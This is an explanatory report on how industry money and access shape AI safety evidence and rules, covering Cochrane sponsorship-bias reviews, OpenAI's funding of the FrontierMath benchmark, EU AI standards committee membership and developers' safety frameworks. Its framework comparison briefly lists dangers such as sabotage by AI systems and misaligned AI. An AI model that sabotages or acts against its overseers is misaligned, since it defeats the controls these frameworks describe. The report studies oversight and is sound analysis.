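The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. The review combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

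In 2020 Nejstgaard and colleagues published a second review, Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, which examined whether authors and committee members with financial conflicts were more likely to recommend a treatment. Both reviews report risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means favourable results were 27% more common in the group with industry money. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if 50 of every 100 documents without such ties were favourable.

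| What the review compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Favourable per 100, if 50 without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored studies: results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 64 |
| Sponsored studies: overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 67 |
| Conflicted authors: clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 63 |
| Conflicted members: advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 60 |
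| Conflicts in guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and literature reviews combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 63 |

The sponsored studies did no worse than the others on the usual checks of method, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. They did better on one check, more often keeping patients or researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks cannot explain the bias. Officials who ask only whether a company's study followed a sound method could therefore miss the bias.

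Companies might get better results partly because they fund the drugs most likely to work. That would not explain why conclusions agreed with results less often in the sponsored studies than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. The review's own assessment is more cautious, rating the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. On side effects, the review found only four papers and no clear answer on whether sponsorship made a difference.

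*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials that industry funded alone and 80.1% of those it funded with others. Publishing the full protocol, the detailed plan for a trial, made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one.

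But the effect is not universal. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs, researchers without industry money reported larger benefits. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. Academics may exaggerate too, perhaps because striking results are easier to publish, so research without company money is not automatically a neutral baseline.

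The evidence about guideline authors is weaker than the evidence about sponsored studies. For guidelines alone, the interval in the table runs from slightly fewer favourable recommendations to many more. Nejstgaard and colleagues found a clear result only when they combined four kinds of document, which they had not originally planned to do. Also, 15 of the 21 studies they reviewed compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. This evidence still justifies caution about who sits on a committee that writes safety rules, but it does not prove that conflicted members change those rules.

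### Who holds the models, the data and the grants

AI developers can limit outside study of their products in ways that drug companies cannot once a medicine is on sale. An independent laboratory can buy a pill and analyse it. Outsiders can send questions to a public AI model, but the developer usually decides whether they can examine its internal workings, its training data or the records of how people use it.

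Developers' records matter most for harms that build up slowly. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) points out that detecting whether people are losing skills because they rely on AI, or becoming addicted to it, may require following them through many conversations. A developer can do that with its own logs, while most academics would have to recruit volunteers.

As a partial remedy, *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring any company that releases a leading model to also publish a much smaller one, trained on the same data and for the same objectives. Outsiders could then study the small model freely, after a delay to limit misuse. But small models do not always behave like large ones, so finding no problems in the small one would not show that the large one was safe.

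Developers' knowledge can be a good reason to give them more responsibility. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that developers are best placed to improve safety practices because they employ many of the leading researchers and have more resources than other institutions. One way to use that knowledge is a safety case, in which the developer argues, with evidence, that its model is safe enough. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that regulators who no longer have to specify safe practices themselves may rely more on industry for information and build up less expertise.

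Companies also fund much academic research. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry funds a growing number of AI papers and that other researchers increasingly cite them. These papers were also more insular in their citations and favoured recent work. The findings don't show that the papers' results were wrong or lenient. Large companies may fund strong researchers or give them the computing power for more ambitious work.

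Readers often cannot tell which researchers have ties to industry. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that one in five prominent papers disclosed such ties, although its researchers found ties in about half. Papers with ties also tended to cover different topics from those without. It is unclear from the study whether companies had changed scientists' priorities or had chosen scientists who already shared the companies' priorities.

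Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, write that most scientists know they should report payments and shares. Scientists disagree over whether past funding, joint work or special access to a company's data also count as ties they should report. In AI, special access could matter more than a grant, because a researcher who displeases the company might lose the data needed for the next paper.

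There is some evidence that AI research neglects particular questions, as the food-industry projects did. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only ten dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. The documents that accompanied seven companies' models also contained little about these harms.

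Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for the neglect, one of which is industry influence on universities, and they say the list rests largely on their own perception. The others include legal requirements, which push companies towards risks the law already covers, and the difficulty of measuring a slow decline in someone's skills. A keyword search can also miss papers that use other terms. Even if the neglect is real, company money may not have caused it.

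These studies measure topics, citations and disclosure. They do not compare the findings of company-funded and independent research on the same AI safety question, as the Cochrane review did for drugs. Such a comparison would be harder in AI. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to combine, but two AI safety tests may use different models, prompts and definitions of harm.

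### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

One case involved both a company's money and its access to data. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in advanced mathematics. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch AI posted a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

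*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, drew attention to the change. It reported that many of the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Most apparently believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. By 21 January 2025, Fortune had covered the dispute in Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

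*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives Epoch AI's account of OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, asked for it before the November launch, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch AI told only some of them.

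None of this shows that o3's score was false. In reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said the group could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen.

A verbal promise not to train on the problems is hard to enforce, and it does not stop a developer from running many experimental versions of a model on them and keeping the one that scores best. Even if 20 versions are equally good, the luckiest will score higher than the rest, and a company that publishes that score will overstate the model's ability. Other developers could not do this, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

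Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI promised to tell the public about industry funding and data access, and to tell future contributors before they took part. In April 2026, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) included a notice that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it.

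In 2026 an audit by Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had nothing to do with secrecy. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, so the errors do not seem to have favoured OpenAI. A benchmark can be inaccurate even without company influence, and a company that knows a test well may be the first to notice its faults.

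### Can safety research be an argument against regulation?

Companies can also cite safety research, or the lack of it, as a reason for governments to wait. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that techniques which protect the public can also help companies avoid existing laws or prevent new ones. For example, encrypting messages so that the company cannot read them protects users' privacy, but it also leaves the company with no readable messages to give to a regulator.

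Their main example of heading off new laws is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of these tests was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic said this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies base their own safety frameworks on such tests.

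Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature for binding rules. The remedy is then more research, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and gives governments another reason to wait. Companies pay for some of that research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help finance the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants for work on evaluations, and Meta has funded university researchers to design new ones.

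The contradiction is weaker than it appears. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic calling evaluations "strong evidence" and OpenAI calling them "science-backed", but both quotes come from 2025 documents. The statements about immaturity are older, so the companies may have thought the science had improved by then. A test can also be reliable enough for a company to use when deciding whether to take more care, but too unreliable to use when deciding whether to fine it.

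The claim that the science was immature was probably also true. *From Principles to Rules*, which argues for regulation, also describes many safety practices as nascent. Yew and Judge explicitly allow that the techniques may work and that companies' public reasons for them may be accurate. Their argument is about a second effect, which could exist even if every company were sincere.

The companies' later actions are more informative. Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047 and then endorsed SB 53. It would probably have opposed such binding rules if it had raised the immaturity of the science only to avoid regulation. OpenAI opposed even the amended SB 1047, which is more consistent with that motive.

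But SB 53 makes developers follow safety frameworks they write themselves, so Yew and Judge could take Anthropic's support for it as a sign that companies were steering the law towards their own standards. If support and opposition both confirm the theory, a company's position on a bill cannot test it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* has the same problem. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, treats the government's cooperation with developers as a success for industry. It then says that much of the industry fought SB 1047, even though that bill was narrow.

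Tracing particular clauses would be a better test. According to Yew and Judge, Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts many open-source systems, though not high-risk ones. Google therefore got much of what it wanted, but Mistral benefited too, and Yew and Judge do not show how the exemption entered the text. They identify a plausible way for companies to influence the law but do not establish how often companies have succeeded.

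When a company tells officials that the science is not ready, they can ask what result would show that it is. A company that cannot answer may be asking for an indefinite delay. Governments can also act while acknowledging that the science is immature. They can require developers to run the best available tests and publish the results, and set the pass mark later.

### Philanthropies and campaign groups

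People who distrust company evidence often turn to nonprofits, whose funders have aims of their own. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for example, lists nine grants from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, that total $47.8 million since 2022, about 96% of all the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. The latest, in October 2026, was $22.7 million. The list also includes contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but doesn't give the amounts.

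Coefficient Giving could influence what Epoch AI studies without dictating any findings. A research group that depends so heavily on one donor has a reason to choose questions the donor considers important. If a donor believed that AI was advancing dangerously fast, it might prefer to pay for measurements of rapid progress rather than studies of where AI disappoints. Even if each measurement were accurate, the public could still get a lopsided picture, as it could from the food industry's projects.

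Epoch AI says that it seeks full editorial independence over what it publishes, does not lobby and recommends no policies. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, so it stands to gain if the industry does well. These interests could bias its work in different directions, but nothing in the disclosure shows that any of them has changed a result. The disclosure at least lets readers look for a pattern of bias, which they could not do with FrontierMath in November 2024.

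Beliefs and professional loyalties may matter as well as money. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study of this, covering 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, which radiologists carry out. With so few guidelines, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly less likely to almost five times as likely. Campaigners who have spent years warning about AI and engineers who have spent years building it could be similarly attached to a conclusion.

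Campaign groups also choose which evidence to present. Because civil society organisations cite so many kinds of source, Tran and colleagues call them "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the range of options before officials. But the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported, so their data do not show whether these groups offered officials more options than companies did. A group could cite 50 varied sources that all favour the same rule.

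Campaigners' mistakes can also favour their own cause. The Project On Government Oversight's totals for AI lobbying probably count some fees twice and so overstate the industry's spending. Outsiders could find this likely error because the companies' filings are public. A developer's claim about its own unreleased model is much harder to check, because the developer decides who may test the model.

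## Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The people who write the EU's AI standards work in a committee called JTC 21, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Nobody publishes a list of the people who write the standards, whereas US lobbying reports at least list the lobbyists and their clients. JTC 21's standards for the AI Act cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, while a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models.

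The EU has relied on harmonised standards in its product laws since 1985. Until recently they dealt only with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights as well, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025). The people drafting the standards must therefore decide how a company can show that its software does not discriminate, which is partly a political question.

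### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It normally has six steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards organisations a formal request. Its first request for AI standards, in May 2023, listed ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It sent an amended version in 2025, after the Act had become law.
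2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the text and try to reach a consensus.
3. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body.
4. The national standards bodies vote on the final text. Each one first agrees its position with a "mirror committee" of experts in its own country.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the original request. It can refuse a standard, but it does not take part in writing one.
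6. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

The European Parliament or a member state can still object after that. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

The Commission wanted the AI standards in 2025, but they ran late. That October, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote and publish a standard if the result of its public enquiry is positive, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 starts preparing the next version straight after publication and deals with the comments from the enquiry there. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

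The shortcut gives companies a standard sooner. But if a consumer group finds a serious gap during the enquiry, companies may be able to follow the uncorrected text until the next version is ready. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, so the Commission's review matters more when the shortcut is used.

### The first standard, and a draft on bias

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to govern, document and maintain its high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the subjects of the other standards. Those standards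 were still in development in December 2026, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026).

One of them, prEN 18283, will help determine how companies test AI systems for bias. CEN and CENELEC opened the draft for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano uses the example of software that screens job applications to show why the standard is hard to write. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. The table gives four common definitions of fairness.

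| Definition | What the software must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Recommend the same share of each group | 30 from A and 30 from B |
| Equal opportunity | Find the same share of the qualified people in each group | 40 of the 50 in A and 16 of the 20 in B |
| Predictive equality | Wrongly recommend the same share of the unqualified people in each group | 5 of the 50 in A and 8 of the 80 in B |
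| Predictive parity | Be right equally often about the people it recommends from each group | 80% of those recommended from A are qualified, and 80% from B |

The software cannot meet all four definitions at once. Even if it made no mistakes, it would fail the first, because it would recommend 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. If it had to recommend 30 from each, it would turn down at least 20 qualified people in A and recommend at least ten unqualified people in B. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, and that decision cannot be made on engineering grounds alone.

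The draft leaves the choice to the company that provides the software. The company must identify the groups at risk, choose a measure of bias for each risk and justify it. It must set its error tolerances before it runs the tests, so it cannot loosen them after seeing a bad result. It records all of this in a "bias profile" that is open to regulators but not to job applicants. The company must test its data and the software's output, but the draft only recommends testing the real-world effects on people.

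This approach is reasonable because the right measure of fairness for a hiring tool may be wrong for a credit score. But it also lets a company choose the definition of fairness its product already comes closest to meeting. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards organisations tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could meet every requirement and still cause the harm.

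### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn to identify JTC 21's members. It found 143 people who described themselves as involved, or whom others described that way. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together making up 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Most of the European companies had one representative, but Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees among the 143.

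In March 2025, a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts.

The same group of people could produce both of these seemingly contradictory results. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry because technology companies may be paying them, but a consultant filling in a questionnaire might choose "independent". In the observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. Adding only seven of the 24 consultants to that group would make it a majority of 72.

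The observatory's sample also left out many members. The Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the observatory missed 57, and the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. The observatory saw no reason to think some kinds of member were more likely than others to appear in its sample. But consultants look for clients on LinkedIn, so they may be keener than civil servants to mention the committee there.

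The questionnaire is also hard to assess because the Commission did not report how many experts answered it or how many of them were "independents", and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission's statements have changed over time. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority, but said civil society had clearly more experts than in standards work for other safety laws. The membership may have changed over the following months, or the Commission may have used different categories.

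Outsiders cannot determine who writes Europe's AI standards because nobody publishes the committee members' affiliations. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal other participants' identities or employers. When Corporate Europe Observatory formally requested the affiliations in 2025, the Commission replied that it held no document containing them. The committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts in each affiliation category, with clear definitions and the response rate, without naming anyone.

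### Who controls the national votes

National delegations hold the votes in JTC 21, so a count of its experts would not show who controls its decisions. Some national standards bodies publish the members of their AI committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, two of the 89 members came from civil society. These figures are better evidence of industry's weight than the LinkedIn count because they come from official lists, but they cover only three countries.

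A large company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One unnamed expert told the observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country. The observatory's sources suspected that companies also pay consultants to join committees in countries where they have no office, but could not prove it because consultants do not have to declare their clients.

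Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed, but an experienced head can influence the committee while it forms that position. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, just before the AI Act passed, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November.

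Many people on these committees do very little. An officer of one national AI committee told the observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five did the writing. A committee with a balanced membership could therefore still produce a text that came mostly from companies, and one with an industry majority could produce a text drafted by a few active academics.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

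The best documented case of large companies seeking something from JTC 21 concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use it for the AI Act's quality-management duty. A multinational that already followed the international standard would then have had little left to do in Europe. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, edited both ISO/IEC 42001 and JTC 21's work on quality management.

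The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, mainly because the standard uses "risk" to mean risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, if a hiring program wrongly rejected many older applicants, a company that considered only its own risks might leave the program alone because fixing it would cost more than the likely lawsuits. The AI Act requires the company to start from the harm to the applicants.

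Hallensleben gave Corporate Europe Observatory a second reason: ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the two did not fully match. JTC 21 agreed to go through the subject line by line, following the international standards where they fitted and departing from them elsewhere. The result was EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to it from the beginning.

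If the expert's account is right, some of the world's largest companies lost this dispute even though an employee of one of them was editing the text. They could not dictate a standard, at least on a point where the Commission had taken a firm position.

The dispute also held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some committee members suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level, but offered no direct evidence. Smith gives more ordinary reasons. The Commission had asked for standards on subjects with no established practice, and JTC 21, which Smith calls one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, had to reach a consensus on them.

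International standards may still influence the European ones in less visible ways. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of the international standards, and six of those editors represented companies. Under agreements with the international organisations, CEN and CENELEC are also supposed to give priority to international work if it meets European legal and market needs. The Commission rejected one international standard, but a company's wording could still enter a European standard through another.

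### Time, cost and secrecy

Civil society groups say the process is open to them but hard to follow. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and collecting everyone's feedback is a full-time job. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One participant from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to the committee's documents and had to work alongside people with twenty years' experience of standards.

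EU law gives four groups of interests a right to take part, and the EU funds an organisation to represent each of them. The table shows each organisation's average yearly funding, according to the European Commission.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
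| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover standards for every kind of product, not only AI. The Commission says EU funding covers most of the four organisations' costs, but accepts that long procedures, the expense of taking part and a lack of expertise in standardisation still hold them back. None of the four can vote on JTC 21's standards, so they have to persuade the national delegations.

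Civil society groups have even less access at the international level, where they have no automatic right to attend meetings. Dornier said that following both the European and international work would take twice the resources. Many company experts already work at both levels, and some told JTC 21 that they were about to discuss a subject in the international committee, where most civil society groups could not join them.

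Even reading a finished standard can cost money. DIN (2026) sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80, which is trivial for Microsoft but less so for a small charity that wants to read a dozen standards.

Civil society also takes part. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, trade unions, equality bodies and children's rights groups. The few civil society experts who followed the working groups told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference.

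### The Commission's defence

The Commission argues that industry must play a central part. Turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes detailed knowledge of how AI systems work, and companies hold much of that knowledge. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so they are well placed to notice a requirement that nobody could meet. Following a standard is voluntary, so one that companies found unworkable would give the public little protection.

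It also points out that the groups with less money hold some important positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Some small businesses sell high-risk AI systems, though, so their interests may differ from those of consumers and workers.

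Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the AI Act to the experts and warn them when a draft is likely to fail the final review, but they cannot vote and do not write the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, how detailed the requirements were, and how the standards fitted together.

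The Commission will use the same checklist for its final review. Among other things, it calls for:

- requirements that are consistent with EU law and do not reinterpret it
- wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices
- tests that others can repeat and that show compliance objectively
- requirements about the product rather than the company's competence or resources

These criteria would exclude many vague standards. The bias draft may test the second criterion, because it lets a company choose its own measure of fairness and its own tolerance for errors, provided it justifies the choice in writing. The Commission will have to decide whether a written justification is enough to stop the choice from being arbitrary.

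The Commission used to hire Ernst & Young to assess draft standards, but it decided to review the AI standards with its own staff and confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory that Ernst & Young would not take part. The consultancy works for several technology companies and has representatives on JTC 21, so it would have had a clear conflict of interest. In-house review is a safeguard, but it depends on the Commission having enough experts and being willing to reject a standard that is already late. If a standard fails, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, and was considering issuing guidance to fill the gaps.

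Corporate Europe Observatory wants the standards organisations to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The European Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its expertise. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but disclosing their employers would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC. Their members earn money by selling standards, and naming the authors' employers would not obviously reduce those sales.

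### Two court rulings and the Ombudsman's decision

The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to treat standards as a private matter. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated a harmonised standard written by a private organisation as part of EU law. It also held that the Commission must subject the standards organisations' work to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts before publication. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because people should have free access to the law.

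Corporate Europe Observatory argued that these principles should also apply to how standards are made. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission had not made the process open or balanced enough. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards organisations produce and how they produce it. She found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

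In its reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and the final check, but it interpreted *Public.Resource.Org* narrowly. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that it must refuse requests for these documents because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

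Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court took no position on whether the public interest might also require the release of minutes, agendas and lists of participants. Under the Commission's interpretation, the public gains a right to read a standard only once it is too late to influence that version. The public enquiry lets people comment earlier on a draft, but it does not reveal who wrote the draft or which alternatives they rejected.

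Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (poor or improper conduct by an EU institution). According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, and it meaningfully reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. It was also working to increase civil society's participation. But Anjinho stressed that the process should be transparent, and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards organisations to open up their procedures.

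The decision supports the Commission's claim that it supervises the work properly. It does not establish whether companies dominate JTC 21, because the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct rather than the committee's. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission says that the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC are for those bodies to decide.

By October 2026, the European Commission had proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The European Parliament and national governments could use it to require standards organisations to publish their experts' employers, and to require consultants to name the clients they represent.

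## What happens when developers write the safety rules they are held to?

JTC 21's standards cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the most detailed safety rules are in frameworks that developers write for themselves. California already requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, New York will do so from January 2027, and the EU's code of practice calls for its signatories to follow theirs. All three let developers decide much of what their frameworks contain.

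### How a safety framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first proposed such frameworks. A framework specifies a danger, a way to test for it, a threshold at which it becomes serious, and the safeguards a model above that threshold needs.

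OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with very large harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering work without human intervention.

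OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development as well, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

OpenAI chooses which dangers its safety rules cover, and sets the tests, thresholds and safeguards. The company's leaders appoint a group of employees to review the evidence and make a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

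OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number. If 10,000 people try to get forbidden help from a model, safeguards that stop 99% of them let 100 through, while those that stop 99.9% let ten through. OpenAI could call either result sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the 2025 revision, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

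The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI |
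| Who accepts the remaining risk | The chief executive or a delegate | A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| How rivals affect the rules | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones | Anthropic promises to delay its own models in two situations that depend on rivals | Google DeepMind counts what rivals' public models can already do when it judges the added risk |

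The companies build similar products, but their safety frameworks set thresholds for different dangers. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities, and OpenAI has none for manipulation. Companies can address a danger outside the framework, for example through a usage policy like Anthropic's, but a danger with no threshold does not trigger the framework's safeguards.

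### Raising and lowering the bar

All three companies describe their frameworks as provisional and have revised them several times. The table lists some of the main changes.

| Date | Developer | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Extended the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks | Looser |
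| April 2025 | OpenAI | Required safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, if they reach High on cyberattacks | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its security must stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Stopped promising to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever rivals do | Looser |
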